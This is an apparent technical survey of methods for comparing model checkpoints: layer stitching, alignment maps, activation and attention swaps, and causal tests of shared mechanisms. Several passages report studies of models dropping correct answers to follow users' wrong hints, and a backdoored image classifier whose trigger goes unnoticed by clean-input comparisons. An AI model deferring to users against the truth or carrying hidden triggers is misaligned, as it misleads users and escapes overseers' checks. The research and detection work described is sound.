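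Resetting layers together can also do harm that resetting each one alone does not. In the 152-layer network, resetting all the individually harmless layers at once gave poor results, although Zhang and colleagues found another grouping that let them reset about half the layers together. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) used the same method to look for the layers that store memorised examples, such as training images with wrong labels. It found that resetting the final layers to their weights from earlier epochs had little effect on these examples, and suggests that memorisation is spread over many layers.

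### Crossing early and late layers

When fine-tuning changes a model's late layers, the change may work regardless of what the early layers do, or only with the early layers that were fine-tuned alongside it. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests which is the case by splitting the base and fine-tuned models at about 60% of their depth and running all four combinations of early and late layers.

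1. Give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompt, and let each choose its most likely next token until they disagree. Call the fine-tuned model's choice t⁺ and the base model's choice t⁻.
2. Run the four combinations on the prompt and all the tokens chosen so far. The late layers always process the whole text again, so no stored results from the wrong model leak in.
3. In each combination, record the margin Y, which is the score of t⁺ minus the score of t⁻. These scores are logits, so adding 1 to the margin multiplies the odds of t⁺ against t⁻ by about 2.7.

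U_B and U_D are the activations that the early layers of the base model and its fine-tuned descendant produce, and L_B and L_D are the two models' late layers.

| | Base late layers | Fine-tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | Y(U_B, L_B) | Y(U_B, L_D) |
| Fine-tuned early layers | Y(U_D, L_B) | Y(U_D, L_D) |

Δ_B is the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones when the early layers come from the base model, Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B). Δ_D is the effect of the same replacement when the early layers are fine-tuned, Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B). The interaction is C = Δ_D − Δ_B. If C is near zero, the late-layer change works about equally well after either model's early layers. If C is positive, it works better after the fine-tuned early layers.

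| Comparison | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its late layers multiplied the odds of its preferred token by about 31 after the base model's early layers and by about 26 after its own, a difference within the margin of error. So fine-tuning changed the late layers substantially, and the effect of that change hardly depended on the changes to the early layers. In the five instruction-tuned models, by contrast, the late layers multiplied the odds by only 2.1 after the base model's early layers but by 11.5 after their own. These models come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and have 4 to 32 billion parameters. C was positive for each, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53.

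C is Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B), and swapping the roles of the early and late layers gives the same number. Zhou describes a positive C as late changes depending on early ones, but C is equally the extra effect of the early changes when the late layers have changed too.

The interaction varies a lot between models fine-tuned from the same base. On one set of 1,400 prompts, it was −0.54 for OpenMath2, +1.57 for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama, and +0.46, +1.73 and +2.20 for three successive stages of Tulu 3. All of these started from the same weights, so different starting coordinates can't explain the spread, though different training data and methods could. Further training doesn't always create an interaction. When Zhou continued training Llama on code or biomedical text, the interaction stayed within 0.02 of zero on these prompts, though it reached +0.28 for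 the biomedical model on biomedical prompts.

C describes single tokens where the two models disagree, so it doesn't represent typical text. Choosing the first disagreement also makes C larger; at randomly chosen later disagreements, it was 56% as large. Still, the effect is big enough to change what a model writes. In the five instruction-tuned pairs, replacing the late layers made t⁺ the top choice in 22% of cases when the early layers were from the base model and in 51% when they were from the fine-tuned model. One such token can affect a whole solution. On school mathematics problems, Meta's model reached the right answer 74.9% of the time when it continued from its own token and 71.7% when it continued from the base model's. Zhou did not have the hybrids write whole answers.

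### Does aligning the two spaces change the result?

An identity stitch assumes both checkpoints use the same coordinates. If fine-tuning had rotated the residual stream, fine-tuned late layers might have less effect after base early layers only because they were reading along the wrong directions. C could then be positive without any real dependence between the two changes.

Zhou used a Procrustes map to test whether one rotation of the whole stream had caused the effect. For each of the five instruction-tuned pairs, Zhou fitted the map to activations on half of the prompts and measured the interaction on the other half. If one rotation had caused the effect, undoing it should have brought the interaction much closer to zero, but the average was +1.609 without the map and +1.615 with it.

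This is the most direct evidence on whether researchers need to align a base model with its fine-tuned version before stitching them. A rotation made almost no difference for these five pairs, though mismatches that a rotation can't correct could still contribute. The location of the cut didn't explain the positive interaction either. The average interaction was positive at every cut from 40% of the depth to the final block, although it fell from +1.67 to +0.34.

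We can't extend the result to two distant pretraining checkpoints. Instruction tuning starts from a fully pretrained model, whereas McCann's two checkpoints span nearly all of pretraining. An autoencoder transferred between those checkpoints failed without a rotation.

### The same answers, learned from different cues

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what makes the interaction large or small. Zhou therefore fine-tuned pairs of models that differed in only one respect. Both models in a pair learned to give the same answers to the same short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, and with the answer reversed. One model received the format as an ordinary instruction, and the other as a made-up code, such as "::DAX::", that always stood for the same format.

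After training, every model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The table shows the average interaction over three training runs of each kind.

| Base model | C with ordinary instructions | C with made-up codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +0.92 | +6.49 | +5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.86 | −0.68 | +4.18 |

The codes raised C in all six pairs of runs. Zhou suggests that a base model's early layers already recognise an instruction such as "answer in JSON", so fine-tuned late layers can use their output. A new code has no learned meaning in the base model, and the fine-tuned early layers may have learned to interpret it. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't show what the layers compute.

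For Llama, C remained negative in two of the three runs with codes, meaning that the new late layers had a larger effect after the base model's early layers than after the fine-tuned ones. This may be because the fine-tuned early layers already favoured the right format, leaving the late layers less to add. So the codes increased the dependence between early and late changes, but did not always make the late changes work best with the fine-tuned early layers.

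The size of the increase is also uncertain for Qwen. When Zhou used only the correct token's score, without subtracting a competitor's, the increase was 2.15 for Qwen, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 5.05. For Llama it was 4.13, almost the same as before. The direction of the effect is well supported. It means two models can learn the same answers from the same base while dividing the computation differently between their layers, a difference that testing their answers alone would not reveal.

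### Which layers carry a changed judgment?

Laubrock used identity stitches to locate a change that made models worse at judging whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The score, d′, measures how well a model's preferences separate the two groups. It is 0 for guessing and negative if a model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On 238 textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered d′ in both Apertus and OLMo 2.

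| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base layers below, fine-tuned above | Fine-tuned layers below, base above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (first 8 layers swapped) | −0.50 (first 8) |
| OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (first 16) | −0.48 (first 6) |

In both models, performance depended mostly on whether the early layers came from the base or the fine-tuned model. Early layers from the base model restored its performance even when all the later layers came from the fine-tuned model. When fine-tuned early layers were followed by base layers, performance showed the full decline. This is surprising if one expects fine-tuning to change mainly the final steps that turn a model's internal information into an answer.

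The result held only partly for short chat messages. Replacing the fine-tuned model's early layers with the base model's again removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning. But copying the first eight fine-tuned layers into the base model was not enough to produce the effect, which appeared only when Laubrock copied the first 16.

For another judgment, whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, the important layers were in the middle. Fine-tuning improved the models' answers, raising d′ from 0.63 to 3.20 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. A fine-tuned model kept the improvement when its first 8 layers came from the base model but lost it when the first 16 did, so the changes in layers 9 to 16 were essential. Probes could separate true from false statements perfectly in both base models, so the information was present before fine-tuning,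 but the models didn't use it properly.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models, in both directions. To explain the results, it proposes that late layers depend more closely on their neighbours than middle layers do. If so, the damage from a swap depends on where the cuts fall as well as on what the swapped layers had learned.

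### Hybrids that do better or worse than both parents

Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on these summaries, and six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2 scored reliably outside the range between their two parents. If fine-tuned layers simply carried a share of the change, every hybrid would have scored within that range. Apertus scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it, but the hybrid with eight fine-tuned layers at the bottom scored −0.50, and the hybrid with only one scored 0.73.

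To check whether stitching disturbs the models in general, Laubrock repeated it with judgments of whether statements about various facts were true. Fine-tuning had barely changed these judgments. Nearly all the hybrids stayed close to their parents. The largest deviation was 0.02 in Apertus and 0.08 in OLMo 2, compared with 0.46 and 0.15 on the textbook summaries.

This control rules out severe general damage, but it was an easier test than the textbook summaries. Both parent models judged the facts well, with d′ between 1.4 and 1.8, but they were close to guessing on the summaries, so a slight disturbance could reorder the texts and change the score a lot. Laubrock points out that a proper control would use a judgment that is near chance and unchanged by fine-tuning, but did not run one. Some of the extreme scores could therefore be side effects of joining layers that had never been used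 together.

### Why copied weights don't show where the work happens

Copying early layers from one checkpoint into another can transfer a behaviour even when later layers compute it, because the early layers may only change what the later layers receive. Suppose both checkpoints have identical late layers that can answer questions, but do so only when an early layer writes a 1 along a certain direction. The base model's early layer writes a 0, and fine-tuning changes it to a 1. Copying that one layer into the base model transfers the whole behaviour, even though the late layers compute the answers.

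An experiment by Gupta and colleagues may be a real example. They studied how models abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In chat format, the Llama 3.1 8B base model chose the hinted wrong answer on 21% of the test prompts. When they replaced its first 12 layers with those of Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, it did so on 90%, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned checkpoint itself.

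Those early layers probably didn't contain the tendency to follow hints. In plain text, without the chat format, the base model already gave up 75% of its correct answers when it saw a hint. In Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, resetting just eight attention heads in middle and late layers to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 92% of the switched answers. Copying the first 12 layers also raised the base model's accuracy without hints from 3% to 72%. The copied layers seem to have mainly helped the model answer questions in chat format, which allowed an existing tendency to appear.

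Activation patching can narrow down where the difference is. It replaces a model's activations at chosen tokens with those from another run, here the other checkpoint's run on the same prompt. Patching every token after a given layer is the same as an identity stitch at that layer, so the two methods don't provide independent evidence. Patching only some tokens locates the difference more precisely.

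Laubrock exchanged activations between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints of Apertus and OLMo 2. After layer 16, halfway through the models, exchanging the activations at the tokens of the text hardly changed the authorship judgments. Exchanging those after the text, at the question in the prompt, transferred the full difference between the checkpoints. In Apertus, the text tokens carried some of this difference up to layer 12, but in OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer.

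Fine-tuning also improved OLMo 2 and Apertus similarly on negated statements, but by changing different stages of processing. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations at the statement's tokens into the base model after layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, this never transferred more than 23%, while inserting activations at the tokens after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10.

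Even these results don't show exactly where the computation happens. By layer 10, attention has already moved information from a statement into the tokens after it, and a patch transfers all of that information at once. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction for patches between a base model and a specialised version of it, using activation patching to find where information starts to affect the output and a separate method to find which weights supply it.

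### Swapping attention patterns

Some parts of a model, such as attention patterns, can be moved between checkpoints without aligning the residual stream. For each token, an attention pattern contains the weights that determine how much information a head takes from that token and each earlier one. These weights correspond to tokens in the text, not to axes of the stream, so rotating the stream leaves them unchanged. The swap requires only that the head has the same role in both checkpoints, which is likely when one checkpoint was trained from the other.

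Gupta and colleagues used this to study reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. This stage had made both models more susceptible to hints, meaning that a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by more than before. On a set of mild hints, the increase was about 7 percentage points in each model. They ran the checkpoints from before and after this stage on the same prompts and recorded the attention patterns in six middle layers. They then ran each checkpoint with the other's patterns, using its own weights for everything else.

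For hints that suggest an answer, the swap moved Tulu's susceptibility 72% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's, and OLMo's 61% to 62%. It worked in both directions, and answers without hints stayed correct. The differences in susceptibility between checkpoints are small, and the main test used only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo. But two other kinds of hint gave similar results. For these, the swap closed 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases where the difference was large enough to measure.

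Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set of layers. This test failed in Tulu, where some random sets included layer 17, which contains an important head for following hints, and moved 63% to 74%. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded this layer and the other layers known to matter, and none moved as much as 30%. This supports a role for the middle layers, but it doesn't show that they are the only place where the difference can be transferred in Tulu. The researchers also chose to exclude these layers only after seeing the first results.

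The swap doesn't show that reinforcement learning changed the weights of those six layers, either. The attention patterns in layer 10 depend on what layers 0 to 9 write to the residual stream, so a swapped-in pattern also reflects changes in those earlier layers.

Written text can also pass between checkpoints without alignment, since they share a vocabulary. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave three successive post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B one another's written working for addition problems, then asked each for the answer. All three did better with the final checkpoint's working, and they were about equally accurate when given the same working. So the final checkpoint improved by writing more useful steps, rather than by gaining a special ability to read its own working. The experiment reveals little about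 the checkpoints' activations, because only text passed between them.

### Stitches across pretraining

No one seems to have published an experiment that stitches together two distant pretraining checkpoints of a language model, with or without a fitted map. The closest results come from image classifiers. Bansal and colleagues used a fitted map to join networks trained for 80 and 160 passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues reset single layers to their earlier weights without a map.

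Some studies of language models compare results across pretraining without combining parts of different checkpoints. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) follows how Pythia acquires grammatical mechanisms between steps 1,000 and 143,000, patching activations from one sentence into another to find the components responsible. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) measures how strongly neighbouring layers of Pythia, OLMo and Amber act together at different points in pretraining by removing the part of a group's output that its layers produce only in combination. Neither method can show whether the late layers of one checkpoint could use the activations of another.

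The missing experiment would take little compute on Pythia. One could join the lower layers at step 3,000 to the upper layers at step 143,000, and the reverse, first directly, then through a Procrustes rotation, and then through an affine map. If the direct stitch failed and the rotation repaired it, the upper layers could use the other checkpoint's activations once the coordinates matched. If only the affine map worked, the difference between the checkpoints would have to include stretching. McCann's results suggest that the direct stitch would do badly, but they don't settle how well the rotated one would work. The rotated autoencoder still left 27% of the variance unexplained, and even a small error can matter if it falls along directions that the later layers use.

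## Does a good alignment show that the same mechanism persists?

Researchers usually align two checkpoints because they want to carry an explanation forward. If someone has worked out how checkpoint A recognises harmful requests, a close-fitting map to checkpoint B seems to show that the explanation still holds. That inference runs through four statements:

1. A simple map carries A's activations close to B's, even on inputs left out of the fit.
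2. So both checkpoints hold the same information at that layer.
3. So the later layers of both checkpoints use the information in the same way.
4. So both checkpoints produce the behaviour by the same mechanism.

Each "so" can fail even when the statement before it is true.

### What a good fit can leave out

Suppose one direction in checkpoint A's activations accounts for 0.1% of the variance and determines whether the model refuses a request. Suppose further training then removes that direction and changes nothing else. The best rotation still explains 99.9% of the variance at checkpoint B, although the model has lost the behaviour.

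At width 512, the average direction holds about 0.2% of the variance, so a share of 0.1% isn't unusually small. Later layers can also multiply a small component by large weights, so variance is a poor guide to importance. A component with large weights can also matter little. In one of McCann's bracket-tracking models, two attention heads had output weights about as large as those of heads that mattered, yet disabling either one raised the loss by less than 0.0001.

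Fitting a map from B back to A and scoring it only along the refusal direction would reveal the loss, because the score would be 0% no matter how good the overall fit was.

The residual stream can also hide a change because it adds up the outputs of many layers. Suppose layer 10's contribution makes up 5% of the variance after that layer, and training replaces it with something unrelated of the same size. The old activations, used without any map, still explain 90% of the variance in the new ones, and an affine map can explain up to 95%, because the contributions from the layers below haven't changed. Since the stream is a sum, the rotation R fitted to the whole stream should also map layer 10's contribution, so researchers can apply R to that contribution alone and score it separately.

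Statement 2 also needs a narrower meaning of "information". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations at every layer, if one ignores rounding. In that sense, a checkpoint saved before training already holds all the information about its input that any later checkpoint could. Training changes which properties are easy to read, so a claim that two checkpoints hold the same information must specify what kind of probe can read it.

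### Present in both, used by one

In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks to count up to 20 items and then produce the same number of response tokens. A recurrent network carries information forward only in its hidden state, so it has to keep the count there. Earlier work had found that transformers instead recount the previous tokens at every step of this task, so replacing a transformer's activations at one position doesn't reset its count the way it would in a recurrent network. CKA scores didn't reflect this difference, and Grant concludes that CKA may overstate how similar the two kinds of network are. When Grant transferred activations between them, the behaviour mostly failed to transfer.

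Those networks had different architectures. The change between checkpoints of one model is likely to be subtler. In Olmo 3, for example, one direction stayed almost fixed while steering along it became more effective.

Stitching tests use more directly than a fit does, though a stitch can also succeed between networks that detect unrelated things.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can even share a representation and then compute different things from it. A well-known example is in modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. One network used ordinary attention, and the other used fixed, equal attention weights for both inputs.

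Both networks placed the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a sits at (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of computing the answer from these positions.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

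The pizza algorithm averages the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The line from the centre through the midpoint identifies the sum, and the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs. The score for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)). Computing this score needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute.

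Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm can't distinguish sums from a single circle when the two inputs are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

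They used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Lower values suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% | clock |
| Share of the correct answer's score variation unrelated to a − b | 0.17 | 0.85 | pizza |

"The Clock and the Pizza" concluded that one network used the pizza algorithm and another used the clock algorithm. If both networks used the same circles, a rotation could map one set of embeddings exactly onto the other, but this perfect fit would not show that the networks then do different arithmetic on those embeddings.

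Later work disputes whether the trained networks differ in this way. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two networks and examined groups of neurons tuned to the same circle. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. Plotted in those two dimensions, the inputs filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and not just the edge of a circle, as the clock algorithm predicts. They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The results for ordinary and constant attention were nearly indistinguishable.

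*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. It argues that "despite their low level differences", both networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it.

The clock and pizza formulas are different algorithms that can start from the same embeddings, so matching embeddings don't prove that the mechanism is the same. It is now doubtful, though, that ordinary training produces a true clock. Zhong and colleagues looked at gradients and output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the neurons' inputs. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how much detail belongs to a "mechanism", which anyone comparing checkpoints has to settle before choosing a test.

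### Similar activations, different component effects

McCann's separately trained bracket models are a more direct test of statement 4. A rotation between the models' activation spaces almost fully restored an autoencoder's reconstructions. McCann then asked whether the same components mattered in each model.

1. Take one model and disable each of its ten components in turn by replacing the component's output with its average.
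2. Record how much the loss rises each time.
3. Align a second model's weights with the first by searching over changes that leave its outputs the same, such as reordering the attention heads and rotating the stream.
4. Disable the second model's components in the same way, and correlate the two lists of effects.

Across four pairs of models, the correlations between component effects were 0.69, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.52. McCann had set a threshold of 0.99 in advance. One model's component effects therefore accounted for only 27% to 48% of the variation in the other's, although the models' outputs were nearly identical.

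This is good evidence that matching activations don't guarantee matching component effects, but it doesn't precisely measure how much those effects differ. With ten points, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. One or two components could also largely determine the correlation, because the effects were very unequal. In the first model, disabling one head raised the loss by 23, while disabling some others had almost no effect. The weight alignment was also imperfect, and if the search paired a head with the wrong counterpart, the correlation would fall even if both models contained the same heads.

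Two checkpoints of one run mostly avoid the pairing problem, because each head at B developed from the same head at A. The experiment would be easy to repeat on Pythia if researchers disabled the components instead of estimating the effects with attribution patching, the quickest gradient-based method. McCann tried attribution patching on the six layers of a finished Pythia-70m, and its estimates had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the component's mean output to its actual output, had a correlation of 0.98.

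### Inputs that nobody tested

A map fitted on ordinary text describes the checkpoints only on ordinary text. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, show why this matters with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. They trained a network to read digits in photographs, then continued training after stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The network then answered 9 for 96% of stamped images, and its test accuracy on clean images was still 81%.

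They compared checkpoints from before and after the change to see which similarity scores reflected it. The table shows how much higher the average similarity was within each period than between the two periods.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the answer 9 only | 0.43 |

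The comparison on stamped images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Comparing outputs on clean images nearly missed the change. A map between hidden activations on clean images could easily miss it too, because those images don't contain the trigger, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Tensor similarity needs no images because it works from the weights. It requires an architecture in which each layer multiplies two linear functions of its input instead of applying a function such as ReLU. Every output is then a polynomial in the input, and its coefficients can be calculated from the weights.

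1. Write the coefficients of each network as a table.
2. Average the entries that multiply the same inputs in a different order. One network might compute x₁x₂ and another x₂x₁. Their tables would have a 1 in different places and a cosine of 0, but after averaging, both have ½ in both places and a cosine of 1.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between the tables, with the entries weighted so that the result equals the networks' average agreement on random inputs from a bell curve.

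A score of 1 means the two networks compute the same function on every possible input, up to a positive scale factor. For deep networks, the coefficient tables would be enormous, so the calculation goes layer by layer without building them.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model of this kind. Activation-based similarity scores separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions. In a modular addition network, the function kept changing after accuracy on new examples had reached 100%.

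Tensor similarity doesn't apply to Pythia or other standard transformers, because their layers are not polynomials. When researchers apply it to whole networks, it compares only the functions the networks compute, so two networks that compute the same polynomial through different internal steps score 1. Applying it to matching parts of two networks would partly solve this problem, but the experiments focus mainly on detecting changes, not on finding the components responsible.

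### A mechanism can survive a poor alignment

A poor alignment doesn't by itself show that the mechanism has changed, either. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' experiments, one design received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its first-layer activations needed four dimensions, a cosine and a sine for each input. The pizza disc has two, the sum of the cosines and the sum of the sines. An affine map from the four dimensions to the two fits perfectly, but the best affine map in the other direction explains only half the variance. They nevertheless argue that both designs compute the answer in essentially the same way, with the disc as a flattened version of the larger shape.

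*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a similar case in language models. In a task called indirect object identification, a model should, for example, continue "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that Pythia models of different sizes solve this task with the same circuit, a set of components that work together, but that larger models use more components.

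A mechanism could also move during training. Suppose A computes the right name in layer 3 and B computes it in layer 5, by the same steps. A map between the two streams after layer 4 would fit badly along the relevant direction, because only A's stream contains the name by then. A's stream after layer 4 might still match B's after layer 6. A poor fit at one layer is therefore a reason to compare other layers before concluding that the mechanism is gone.

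### Changing one variable at a time

Stronger tests intervene in the network. They start from a proposed algorithm with intermediate variables, then check whether changing the network's version of a variable has the same effect as changing that variable in the algorithm. The basic operation is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that replaces some of the activations on one input (the base) with the corresponding activations from another (the source).

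*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that answers "true" only if both inputs are 1. The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two hidden values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. The proposed algorithm stores each input as a separate variable and checks that both are 1.

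1. Run the base input (0, 1). The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94.
2. Run the source input (1, 1). The hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28.
3. Replace the base's first hidden value with the source's, giving 0.60 and 0.94.
4. Let the network finish. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it answers "false".

The algorithm predicts "true", because changing the first variable to 1 makes both variables 1. The network solves the task perfectly, but the test fails because the swap is done in the wrong coordinates. If researchers rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the swap and forward again afterwards, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, and the network outputs "true".

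In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search finds it by gradient descent. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts an orthogonal matrix until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The final score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of correct answers on new pairs of inputs.

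Geiger and colleagues scored 100% on a network that compares two pairs of items and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. They also scored 100% on a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another. For that model, they used a single variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the variable could be split into the identities of the two words, so swapping it had swapped both words, and later layers could still work out how they were related. Even with a perfect score, researchers can therefore locate a computation earlier in the network than where it happens.

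The method could extend a Procrustes alignment between checkpoints. Suppose distributed alignment search finds k perpendicular directions of length 1 at A that hold a variable, written as the rows of a matrix V. With a rotation R fitted on ordinary text, the corresponding directions at B are the rows of VR. An interchange intervention at B replaces x_base with

x_base + (x_source − x_base)(VR)ᵀ(VR),

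which changes only those k directions. If the intervention works at B with no further fitting, B keeps the variable where the alignment predicts, and its later layers use it as A's do. If it fails, but a fresh search at B succeeds, the variable has moved relative to the rest of the space.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant's method removes the need to propose a detailed algorithm. It looks for a part of each network that the other can use.

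1. Give each network its own rotation, with a scale factor, and use it to transform that network's activations.
2. Replace the first k transformed coordinates of network B with those of network A, leaving B's other coordinates alone.
3. Transform the result back into B's original coordinates and let B continue.
4. Train both rotations so that B now behaves as A would have done.
5. Train on swaps from B to A at the same time, and on swaps between different inputs within each network.
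6. Test on new inputs and report the score for the direction that works worse.

Model Alignment Search is stricter than stitching in two ways. First, a stitching layer overwrites the receiver's whole activation vector, so it only has to produce one vector that works for each behaviour, whereas Model Alignment Search has to work while most of the receiver's vector stays in place. Second, a stitching layer can read directions that don't affect the sender's own behaviour. Model Alignment Search also swaps activations within each network, which pushes the search towards directions that do affect that network's behaviour. On pairs of recurrent counting networks, stitching was nearly perfect with only two dimensions, while Model Alignment Search needed about four.

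Grant also applied it to versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, some fine-tuned to be toxic and others not. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a non-toxic one. This is close to comparing checkpoints, since all the models started from the same weights.

Grant acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity from the swapped part. It also tests only whether the networks use that part interchangeably, so the layers below could still compute it from different cues in each network.

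### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva propose a definition of sameness that doesn't require describing the mechanism. In their terms, an interpretation is a high-level account of how a model solves a task, and an implementation is any model that fits that account. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. When the match is only approximate, the distance between them is the furthest any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other.

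Nobody can list every implementation, so their test, called congruity, uses samples.

1. Identify the components that the model doesn't need for the task, and alter them to create variants with the same mechanism.
2. Take two variants of model 1 and one of model 2. Fit linear maps in both directions between their activations, and check whether the first variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of model 2.
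3. Do the same with the models' roles reversed, and repeat with new variants.

If the mechanisms are the same, the sibling should be closer only about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. Congruity falls to 0.5 if the sibling is closer 75% of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on transformers they built by hand to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Congruity was high between variants of the same design, averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On indirect object identification, where earlier work had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

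Congruity improves on a single alignment score because it compares the difference between two models with the differences among variants of one model. However, step 1 requires a known circuit, and finding one is often the hard part. The result may also depend on how much the variants differ, since variants that are nearly identical would almost always be closest to other variants of the same model.

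Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect alignment with equivalence. Let d be the error of the linear maps between the two models' activations, and D the distance between their interpretations. Then, leaving out one small error term from the first line,

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + s

D ≥ (d − s)/(L + 1).

Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. The slack s combines the difference between the models' outputs with the error from mapping linearly between each model's layers and its output. L measures how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations.

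If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 1, the first bound guarantees only that D is at most 2.1, even for an almost perfect fit with d = 0.05 and s = 0.05. A small d is strong evidence only when an interpretation is so detailed that all its implementations look alike.

The second bound lets us prove a difference from a poor alignment. For example, if d = 0.5, s = 0.1 and L = 1, then D is at least 0.2. In the modular addition example, the first layer can't be converted linearly into the answer, so the slack is large and the bound is consistent with the example but gives no useful information. The same will often be true of early layers in language models.

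### Can a flexible map match anything?

Sutter and colleagues raise a serious objection to causal matching. They prove that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for that task. Their main assumptions are that the activations at every layer still identify the input, and that every layer can produce every possible output.

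A sufficiently complex map can act as a lookup table. It can assign each input's activations the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

This problem also occurred in their experiments. They tested a proposed algorithm for indirect object identification on Pythia checkpoints, using rotations and more flexible neural networks as maps. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. Anyone relying on that map would conclude that the mechanism had persisted since before training began. The rotation came close to perfect accuracy only in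 the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues note that the proof shows a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. This limit is only partly reassuring, since they did learn such maps and tested them on new examples.

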